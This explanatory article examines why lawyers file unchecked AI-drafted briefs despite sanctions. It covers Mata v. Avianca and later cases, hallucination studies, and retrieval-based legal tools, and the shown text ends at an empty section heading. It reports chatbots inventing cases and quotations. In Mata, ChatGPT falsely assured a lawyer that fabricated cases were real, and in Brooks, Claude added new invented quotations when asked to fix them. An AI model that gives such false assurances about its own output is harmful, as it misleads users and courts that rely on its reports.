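# Why lawyers file AI output without checking it, despite known sanctions

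## What lawyers must check, and what they say when they have not

Since 2023, judges in the United States and dozens of other countries have caught lawyers, and people representing themselves, citing court decisions that do not exist. Usually someone asks an AI system to research or draft a document for court, the system supplies references to earlier cases, and nobody looks them up before filing. Many judges respond with sanctions, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, removal from the case, or referral to the bar authorities who discipline lawyers. Lawyers still file unchecked AI output, even though the press has reported these sanctions since *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in June 2023, and bar associations run courses on the subject.

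American courts decide disputes largely by reference to earlier decisions, so a legal argument depends on the cases it cites. A false citation makes the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff search for something that doesn't exist, and if they miss the error, it can end up in a judgment. Using AI is not itself an offence. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals said they use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, at work. Lawyers also use legal research products, which are AI tools that companies such as Westlaw and Lexis sell and link to their legal databases.

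### How a model writes a citation to nothing

A language model generates text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Legal citations suit this process well because their form is so rigid. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)" gives a case name, volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter* (second series), the page where the decision starts, the relevant pages, the court and the year. Every part looks right, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that the decision on page 348 of that volume is a different one, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A model trained on many citations can produce a new one in perfect form that matches no real case.

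Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the way developers grade models encourages them to keep guessing, because under accuracy scoring a model that always guesses beats one that abstains when uncertain. Demir (2026) tested this problem in law in *Commit or Abstain?*, using 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Demir blanked out the phrase stating what a cited case had decided and asked models to pick the missing phrase from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir removed the right answer from the list and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most were small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so the range may not hold for the strongest systems.

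Liu and her co-authors tested how often a model invents cases by giving 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT, the last from late 2025, and looking up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At either of these later rates, most of what a lawyer sees on the page is correct, but if errors were independent, a brief with thirty citations would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and about an 87% chance at the higher.

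### Two errors and two checks

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, or a quotation from one, that an AI system invented. A misdescribed authority is a real case that the filing cites for something the case does not say. The difference matters because lawyers need different work to find them. Verification, which means checking AI output against the original source before relying on it, has two parts here. In an existence check the lawyer looks up the citation to confirm that the case is real. In a support check the lawyer reads the case to confirm that it contains the quotation and supports the point. Liu and her co-authors sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types, which divide between the two checks like this:

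| Error | What is wrong | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No case matches the reference | Existence check |
| Mismatched name | The name belongs to one case, the volume and page to another | Existence check, if the lawyer compares the two |
| Wrong page | The case is right but the passage is not on the cited page | Support check |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | Support check |
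| Misrepresented content | The case is real but does not support the point | Support check |

With a good database, a lawyer can check in a minute that a case exists, but that check will miss three of these five. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeal from Texas, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements of law or fact in one brief, but no invented cases. The brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision reversing a sanction, when the court had affirmed one. Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these errors are harder to recognise than invented cases. Of the 2,203 court matters in the database that Demir consulted in October 2026, 933 involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support.

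### The duty behind the signature

Lawyers had to check their citations long before AI. In civil cases in federal trial courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). According to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who signs certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" that, among other things, the law warrants the filing's legal contentions. The signing lawyer is therefore responsible for the filing, no matter who drafted it or what tool they used. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

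State rules of professional conduct, most of which follow a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), add three duties that bear on AI. The duty of competence requires lawyers to take care in their work and have some understanding of the tools they use. The duty of candour forbids them to make false statements of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and assistants follow the rules. In July 2024 the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* describes the opinion as the current ethical framework for lawyers who use generative AI.

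According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the opinion sets no fixed amount of checking and lets it vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer could read that as permission to check less when the tool is good. Judges in the AI cases have been stricter, and Demir reads their decisions as requiring lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. A few courts are writing the check into their own rules. Florida's Supreme Court did so in late May 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, and dropped it because existing duties already covered the matter.

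### From show-cause order to sanction

Typically the opposing lawyer or a judge's clerk tries to find a cited case and cannot. The opponent may then file a motion for sanctions, after giving the other side 21 days to withdraw the paper. The judge may also act alone by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why a sanction should not follow. In the order, the judge usually lists the suspect passages and asks how they got there. The lawyer files a written answer, and the judge may also hold a hearing and question people under oath. Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* describes a Texas case in which the lawyer deflected so much that the court eventually put his client on the stand, because she had done much of the drafting.

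Under *Rule 11*, as published by Justia, a judge who imposes a sanction must describe the conduct and explain the basis for the penalty. A judge acting without a party's motion cannot impose a monetary sanction unless the show-cause order came before the parties settled or voluntarily dismissed the claims. The rule also limits the penalty to what is enough to deter repetition. Because judges must give reasons, anyone studying the problem has a public account of what the lawyer did and what the judge thought of the excuse.

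*Fletcher* followed this pattern in a written exchange. (An appeal falls outside Rule 11, so the court relied on the matching appellate rule and on its inherent powers.) In December 2025 the judges ordered the lawyer who had signed the brief to explain whether and how she had verified it. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not believe her and sent further questions. She then admitted using AI, but wrote that she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court searched the free legal databases she named for the faulty summaries she blamed and found none. It concluded that she had used AI to draft most or all of the brief and had checked nothing. It fined her $2,500 and added that a franker answer would probably have brought a lighter sanction. Speakers on the subject also advise lawyers to be frank.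 One at an ABA technology conference, as ABA Journal reported, told them to write to the court at once and take the blame.

These written answers are the main record of why lawyers did not check. The lawyers wrote them while facing a possible penalty, and *Fletcher* is a reason not to accept them uncritically.

### How many cases, and whose

Nearly every count of the problem draws on *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris. It tracks decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on content an AI system made up. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The total was 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of the 2,203 matters listed by 19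 October, 1,264 dated from 2026, according to Demir's count.

Within 2026, though, the quarterly numbers fell from 462 to 435 to 376, and the fourth quarter had reached 117 when it was little more than half over. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Whether sanctions also contributed is a separate question.

Lawyers account for less than half of the American entries in the database. Vaquill downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, including 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. UNC Law Library reported a similar split in June, about 60% to 40%. People who represent themselves often have no access to a commercial legal database and no training in how to use one, so their mistakes are easier to explain than lawyers' mistakes. Entries involving lawyers have also grown quickly. *Confronting the Hard Numbers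 Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counted 208 in the United States for all of 2025 and 256 for 2026 by 27 July.

Some Vaquill entries record only a warning, not a sanction. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 116 are flagged for a professional sanction and 158 list a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000.

Charlotin's list excludes bare allegations, with some exceptions, and does not try to cover fake citations in general or the use of AI in general. It cannot include false citations that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer quietly withdrew before any judge wrote about them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A writer for UNC Law Library, after reading many of the decisions, found it "somewhat chilling" that they show only the instances where someone got caught and a court reported it. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that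 many cases, all things considered. Both can be right, because two thousand cases is a small number compared with everything lawyers file, but the true number is higher, and nobody knows by how much. Misdescribed authorities probably make up most of what is missing, because a judge or an opponent has to read the cited case to notice the error.

### What Pfefferkorn's sample can and cannot tell

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, is the best-known attempt to find out which lawyers get caught. Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals. After removing a duplicate and two misfiled cases, she had 114, with court orders dated from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. She read the orders to see whose filing was at fault, checked the court dockets when an order did not name the lawyer,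 and took each firm's size from its website or a directory. She had to guess that some lawyers without a website worked alone.

The 114 cases involved 129 firms or public offices, of which 90% were lawyers practising alone (65) or firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. The court record named the AI tool in just 34 cases. It was some version of ChatGPT in 18 of those, and Westlaw's AI tools were next with 6.

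We can't tell from this sample whether small firms are more careless, because we don't know how many briefs each group files and so can't calculate what share contain an unchecked AI error. Solo lawyers and small firms make up 90% of the sample. If they also write 90% of all briefs, their error rate is the same as that of larger firms. If they write half, their rate is nine times as high, and if they write 95%, it is about half as high. Pfefferkorn calls the American profession "dominated by small and solo practices", so 90% and 95% are both plausible. Even if we knew how many briefs each group files, a difference in error rates could reflect how much each group uses AI or how often anyone catches its errors.

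The figures on tools call for the same caution. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the 34 cases where someone named one, but the mix could be quite different in the other 80, particularly if lawyers find some products easier to admit to using than others. Most entries still didn't name a tool in Vaquill's count a year later, when only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries did. About 57 of those 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

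### What the lawyers tell the court

Charlotin records what happened and how the court responded, but says less about the lawyer's side of the story. *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2025, covers that side. Its reporters picked out dozens of American cases from Charlotin's database in which a lawyer had offered a formal explanation or apology, then found and bought the documents from federal and state court systems. Many of the documents were answers to orders to show cause. The reporters also contacted sanctioned lawyers directly, but few replied.

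The reporters found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Lawyers also blamed computer trouble, illness, bereavement, their own carelessness and pressure to take on more work. This is the reporters' reading of the records they could get, not a measured rate, and it covers only lawyers who chose to explain themselves. Ars Technica's own review found something similar. The most common excuse was not knowing that anyone had used AI on the filing, and lawyers who gave it tended to blame a subordinate.

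Lawyers often give several explanations at once. An Indiana lawyer in 404 Media's collection said they had three days to file a brief, were busy, gave the drafting to a paralegal and did not have time to review the draft carefully. Most explanations for not checking are of a few kinds. Some lawyers say they did not know that a chatbot could invent a case. Others say they assumed that an AI tool from Westlaw or Lexis was as dependable as the database behind it. Some say they signed a filing on the assumption that whoever drafted it had checked it. Others say they lacked time, for example because the filing was due that night or because their caseload left no time to spare.

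The fifth explanation is automation bias, the psychological term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence that it is wrong, or even despite such evidence. Lawyers do not usually plead it by name, but it would account for those whom the other four explanations fit badly. One lawyer in Washington, D.C., for example, told the court about using a Lexis AI tool for months without trouble and failing to heed the company's warning to check the citations.

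## The explanation that lawyers took chatbots for search engines

A search engine can return an irrelevant case, an outdated one or nothing at all, but it does not make up cases. Lawyers have relied on that for decades without having to think about it. A lawyer who takes a chatbot for another search engine would see reason to check whether a case is relevant and whether a later court has overruled it, but little reason to ask whether it exists. If the lawyer then can't find the case elsewhere, the obvious conclusion is that it is hard to get hold of, since many real decisions are unpublished or missing from the cheaper databases.

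This explains more than laziness does, because it also covers lawyers who did some checking. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) traces the early cases to lawyers mistaking a text generator for a database of verified authorities. It notes that lawyers in those cases repeatedly told judges they had not known that AI could make things up, or had thought of the tool as something like Westlaw.

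### What Schwartz did in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for suing. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline bankruptcy had paused that period. He had always practised in state courts and was not admitted to practise in this federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings. LoDuca did not read the cases they cited.

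According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023, Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account and used a cheaper service, Fastcase, with a subscription that gave only limited access to federal cases. (A partner blamed a billing error, according to the live notes of the hearing in Lee's *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*.) Schwartz had never used ChatGPT, but he had heard of it from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

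He first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and got a general discussion that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and each time ChatGPT produced some. The difference between the two kinds of tool matters most when the law offers no support for an argument. A search engine should then find no supporting cases, which shows the lawyer that the support is missing, but a chatbot may invent some. A bankruptcy court in South Carolina has since observed that invented cases are more likely when few or no real ones fit the request, so a lawyer with a weak argument runs the greatest risk of getting them.

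ChatGPT gave Schwartz summaries and excerpts of decisions, never the full text, and he quoted from those. Six of the decisions did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series.

Schwartz did check some of ChatGPT's cases, and he found two of them on Fastcase. He also knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. He tried to look up *Varghese*, and he told the judge that he couldn't find it but had cited it anyway. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched for it before filing the brief on 1 March or only before a later affidavit.

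On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven of them. At the hearing, Schwartz described his reaction: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He said it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made a case up.

### How the belief survived a failed search

A hypothetical example shows why failing to find a case may not shake this belief. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a chatbot has invented a case, and searches for it in a database that lacks half of all real federal cases. Not finding it should raise the lawyer's estimate only to about 2 in 1,000, because many real cases would be missing too. If the database lacked only 1 in 100 real cases, the same failed search should raise the estimate to about 90 in 1,000, enough to cause concern. Misunderstanding the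 tool is therefore most harmful at firms with poor research access, where lawyers often can't find real cases. If a lawyer thinks a chatbot can't invent cases, as Schwartz said he did, no number of failed searches will change their mind.

But Schwartz had reasons to doubt *Varghese* beyond his own failed search. The opposing lawyers couldn't find it either. The explanation that the case was unpublished also contradicted its "F.3d" citation, which refers to the *Federal Reporter*, a series of published decisions. When Castel raised this, Schwartz said he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department", which the judge did not believe from a lawyer with about thirty years of litigation experience. The text of *Varghese* also made no sense. It opens with a widow suing over her husband's death, then becomes the story of a man who missed a flight because the airline had overbooked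 it.

The belief also leaves part of the original failure unexplained. According to Lee, Schwartz told Judge Castel that he did not normally cite cases without reading them. When Castel asked why he had done so here, he answered that he thought ChatGPT was a search engine. People who use search engines still have to open the results. His belief can explain why he didn't suspect that a case was invented, but not why he cited one he had seen only in excerpts. If he had tried to check whether the cases supported his argument, he would have failed on the first one, because there was no full opinion to read.

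### Why the judge found conscious avoidance

On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. Schwartz admitted he thought this was because the court had searched for them and failed to find them. He then prepared an affidavit, which LoDuca signed and filed on 25 April. It attached excerpts and described them as what an unnamed "online database" made available. The affidavit disclosed that one of the cases could not be found, but not that Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* or that everything came from ChatGPT.

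Schwartz's screenshots also show him asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and available on Westlaw and Lexis. In an affidavit in May, he used these answers to suggest that ChatGPT had misled him before he filed. In June he said instead that he had asked only after Judge Castel's show-cause order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was false, and that he took the answer as confirmation that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel counted the contradiction against him.

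The date Schwartz stopped believing in the cases mattered legally. Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, and case law in his circuit requires a judge who does that to find subjective bad faith, not just sloppy research. A person who knew a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it can meet that standard through "conscious avoidance", but not if the judge is persuaded that the person really believed the opposite. A sincere belief that ChatGPT was a search engine would therefore have been a defence.

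Castel found that Schwartz could no longer have held that belief by 25 April, because he had read Avianca's brief, understood the court's orders, and failed to find two of the cases himself. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean in March or April. He based the finding against Schwartz on the April affidavit, and never found that Schwartz had doubted the cases on 1 March. *Mata* therefore supports the search-engine explanation for the original filing, but also shows how soon it stops applying once other people start looking for the cases.

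### Noland: an editor that added quotations

More than two years later, a California lawyer offered much the same excuse for a different use of AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment case, Amir Mostafavi filed an opening brief with 23 case quotations, 21 of them fabricated. The appeals court published its opinion in September 2025 as a warning. *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a handout from the American Public Transportation Association, reprints the opinion. Most of the cases were real, so checking only whether they existed would not have flagged most of them.

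Mostafavi told the court that he wrote the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and then ran the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. He said he had not known that AI could fabricate legal authority. James Mixon, managing attorney at the court that decided the case, wrote in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the tools amplified each other's fabrications instead of catching them.

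The search-engine explanation doesn't fit Mostafavi's case very well, because he was using ChatGPT as an editor. He must also have expected some errors, or he would have had no reason to run the drafts through more tools. If he was telling the truth, he didn't expect that a program asked to improve his writing would add words that no judge wrote.

The court took Mostafavi "at his word" but still fined him $10,000. It held that lawyers must read what they cite whether or not they know about AI's faults. It added that even a superficial look at the literature would have alerted him, and that the State Bar of California had warned about false output in guidance published in November 2023. California law also has an objective test, under which a court can treat an appeal as frivolous because its legal foundation is too weak, without deciding what the lawyer believed. Mostafavi's ignorance still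 helped him somewhat. The judges called the fine "conservative", explaining that he had said his conduct was unintentional and had shown remorse.

### New Mexico: a summary with invented witnesses

Stephen Aarons, a private attorney in Santa Fe, took over the appeal of a man sentenced to life in prison for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, including police testimony, and made-up statements about what the gunman was wearing. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. It also referred him for discipline and barred him from appearing before it until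 that process ends, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026).

Aarons already had the source and wanted a shorter version of it, so he wasn't searching for anything. Someone who knows that chatbots invent cases might still assume that a chatbot working from a transcript can only leave things out. That assumption is wrong for the same reason as Schwartz's, which is that the model writes new text and nothing forces that text to match a source. Aarons said at the hearing that he also trusted the chatbot because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research, as Cole reported in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (2026).

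The justices were incredulous. Justice C. Shannon Bacon told him that lawyers' reliance on AI hallucinations is "an above-the-fold story every single day". Cole also quotes the bench as telling him that he had either buried his head in the sand, which is a choice, or known of the risk and gambled.

A third possibility is that Aarons had heard the stories and thought they were about legal research. Press coverage has mostly been about fake cases, and a lawyer could learn from it to distrust a chatbot's citations and nothing else. Aarons told Reuters that he hadn't understood the degree to which AI could hallucinate, which is a weaker claim than never having heard of it. But even this would not excuse his failure to check the law, which the stories warned about directly. Bot Mutiny reports that his brief also misrepresented two real decisions of the court he was addressing, and that he admitted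 checking neither the facts nor the law.

### Can lawyers still be ignorant?

Judges have largely stopped accepting this excuse. In *Fletcher*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit pointed to the many news stories, training sessions, articles and "judicial entreaties" on the subject, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Federal Court* (2026), on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, reports that a federal court in Tacoma was also unreceptive in July 2026 to a lawyer whose filings contained dozens of inaccurate citations. Restrepo and colleagues think that ethics guidance since 2024, including the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, has substantially weakened the excuse.

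None of this shows how many lawyers are actually ignorant. "Ignorance is no excuse" is a rule about blame, so a judge can apply it to someone who truly didn't know, as the *Noland* court said it was doing. In a July 2025 ruling excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a bankruptcy judge reasoned that if a lawyer could still profess not to know, the lighter sanctions in earlier cases had not deterred people. That reasoning treats the ignorance as possibly real and as a failure of publicity.

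Scott Schlegel, a judge on the ABA's AI task force, said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that too many attorneys still do not understand the technology's limits. Ignorance could be the main cause even though cases rose for most of the period as publicity grew, because the number of lawyers trying these tools may have grown faster than the publicity, and every new user starts out inexperienced.

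Lawyers facing sanctions also have reason to make this plea, because it can reduce the penalty and is hard to disprove. It is easy to believe from a first-time user in early 2023, and Castel himself called the situation unprecedented. By 2026 it needs some support, such as evidence of when the lawyer began using AI and what training they had taken. In Aarons's case the background evidence points against the plea, since the State Bar of New Mexico issued a formal ethics opinion on generative AI in September 2024 and he took on the appeal in 2025. It is now hard to believe that a practising American litigator knows nothing of the problem, but much easier to believe that one doesn't know it extends to editing or summaries.

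### Chatbots that really do search

When Schwartz used ChatGPT, it could not search the web. The main chatbots now can, and they often link to the pages they find, so a lawyer who calls one a search engine is partly right. Lawyers may also mistake AI output for ordinary search results, because Google shows AI-written answers above them. One New York lawyer in 404 Media's collection, explaining errors in a filing, wrote that a clerk reported using Google for the research. Another, confusing the products of three companies, said he had used "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot" and had no idea that such tools could fabricate cases.

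Web search should reduce the number of invented cases, since the model can work from pages that exist, and a link makes it quicker to check that a case is real. But the model still writes the description of each case and can get it wrong. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot with web search the way Schwartz trusted ChatGPT is therefore more likely to get misdescribed cases than invented ones. This would fit the shift Chief Judge Elrod noticed in *Fletcher*, from invented cases to false quotations and false statements of law, although the same shift would occur if models improved and more lawyers checked that cases exist. Court records can't show how much web search helps, because most don't name the tool, let alone its settings.

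The half-true belief gives such a lawyer good reason to think that a case exists, but it doesn't justify leaving the case unread. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that checking that AI citations are real and roughly on topic is not enough, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

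### Lawyers who had already been warned

The ignorance explanation fails for a lawyer who has just seen the tool invent something. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, decided in Louisiana in May 2026, a lawyer named Wilkins used Claude to write a brief and had a law clerk review the draft, and the clerk found invented quotations. Wilkins pointed these out to Claude, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. AFP reported that the judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. He fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge praised Wilkins's candour but found his trust in the second draft "difficult to fathom".

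Like the lawyers who pleaded ignorance, Wilkins used AI to check AI. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, Mostafavi ran his drafts through more AI tools, and Wilkins told Claude to fix its own mistakes. This would make sense if a model could check its answers against a reliable record when asked to be careful. The belief that it can is the part of the search-engine misconception most likely to outlast the publicity, because a person can know that chatbots make mistakes and still think they can find those mistakes on request.

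Even so, Wilkins knew that Claude had produced false quotations in that brief, and he knew how to catch them because his clerk had just done it. A misunderstanding of the technology may explain why he expected the second draft to be better, but it can't explain why he didn't have his clerk check that draft too.

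## The explanation that legal research products were trusted as databases

A lawyer who has read about *Mata* could easily conclude that Schwartz's mistake was using ChatGPT, and that paying for an AI tool from Westlaw or Lexis avoids it. Some lawyers have since had to explain errors they attribute to such tools.

### Why lawyers trust the name

American lawyers learn research on Westlaw and Lexis, and many use them for the rest of their careers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) note in *Hallucination-Free?* that the two companies have historically had a virtual duopoly in legal research. Judges rely on the databases too. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Sixth Circuit judges who suspected a lawyer of filing invented quotations ordered him to produce a copy of every authority from Westlaw or Lexis. A lawyer who looks up a citation in either database and finds a decision has good reason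 to believe that a court wrote it.

The databases do contain mistakes, but people notice and fix them. UNC Law Library recounts that when Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his *Mata* opinion in June 2023, both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text and added links from it to other fake cases. Within a few days, the companies had replaced the text with an image of the fake case and added disclaimers. Every subscriber sees the same stored document, so a single correction reaches everyone. An AI system writes each answer for one user, and if that user misses an error, the company is unlikely to fix it.

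The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes how both companies have since added AI functions to their existing platforms. A subscriber can now get a court's decision and an AI-written description of it under the same brand. The Washington, D.C., lawyer who ignored Lexis's warning had used Westlaw for twenty years before he started using Protégé, Lexis's AI product. He told the court he used it as "a natural language search engine", according to the filing that 404 Media published. Schwartz had said much the same of ChatGPT, but the D.C. lawyer had better grounds for treating his tool that way, because Lexis has a real legal database.

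### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Engineers call the usual way of connecting a language model to a database retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The user types a question, and the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A search system compares those numbers with the numbers for documents in the database and picks a few that look relevant.
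3. The software puts the text of those documents into the model's prompt, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the software shows it with links to the documents.

Magesh and colleagues compare retrieval to an open-book exam. If someone asks a model without retrieval when a court decided an obscure case, it has to generate a year from what it retained in training. With retrieval, the right year should already be in the prompt.

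The search can still bring back the wrong documents. It looks mainly for text similar to the query, which may come from another state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled. In one test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to a different case, which was real and still valid but described *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only that the linked case existed and was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

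Legal research products may return a result even when nothing matches the request. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. General-purpose models showed a similar weakness in Demir's multiple-choice experiment. The best text-generating model answered correctly for 88% of passages when the choices always included the right description of the cited case, but for 78% when it was sometimes missing.

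The model can misstate a case even when the right one is in the prompt. A court opinion contains statements that the court does not endorse, such as the parties' arguments or a lower court's ruling that it is about to reverse. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited one case as recognising that a federal statute was unconstitutional, but the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected it. In another answer, the tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*. Retrieval does not rule out invention, since the tool also cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

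When a legal research product links to a real case, the lawyer can be fairly sure the case exists but would still have to read it to know whether it supports the claim. This is why Magesh and colleagues consider false descriptions of real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

### What the 2024 test measured

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running them, so they could not later choose the questions that made the products look worst. Eighty questions covered general research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise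 reach a solar panel.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. This definition covers both invented material and misdescribed authorities. They counted an answer as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no sources for its main claims. A fourth evaluator regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them.

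| Tool, as tested in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI is another product of Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, and draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers. That helps explain why so many of its answers were incomplete, which lowers its hallucination rate. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and about 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinated.

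These figures count answers with at least one error, so they do not mean that a third of Westlaw's citations were false. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for errors. The researchers chose some questions to expose known weaknesses, but they found hallucinations in every category, and the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to a database.

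The test is now more than two and a half years old, and the Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the products on sale today, but people still quote them as current. In June 2026, for example, UNC Law Library wrote that legal RAG systems "do" hallucinate at 17% to 33%. *Farris* is better evidence that the problem has persisted, because the lawyer's firm acquired its Westlaw tool only in August 2025, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often errors happen.

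### Law students with a retrieval tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In a randomised trial, upper-level law students did legal tasks with Vincent AI, a 2024 legal research product that uses RAG, with OpenAI's o1-preview reasoning model, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The researchers concluded that Vincent AI did so without introducing more hallucinations. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, gave the participants free access but did not fund the trial.

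The two studies can both be right. Magesh and colleagues graded the software's output, while Schwarcz and colleagues graded the work students handed in after using a different product, Vincent AI. Vincent AI may have made few errors, or the students may have removed its errors, and a comparison of finished work can't show which. People working without AI rarely invent cases, so a trial needs a lot of finished work to distinguish a small increase in invented cases from chance.

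The trial strengthens the lawyers' explanation. A lawyer who trusts a legal research product more than a chatbot is relying on a real difference between them, but that difference does not justify not reading the case.

### Did the product really make the error?

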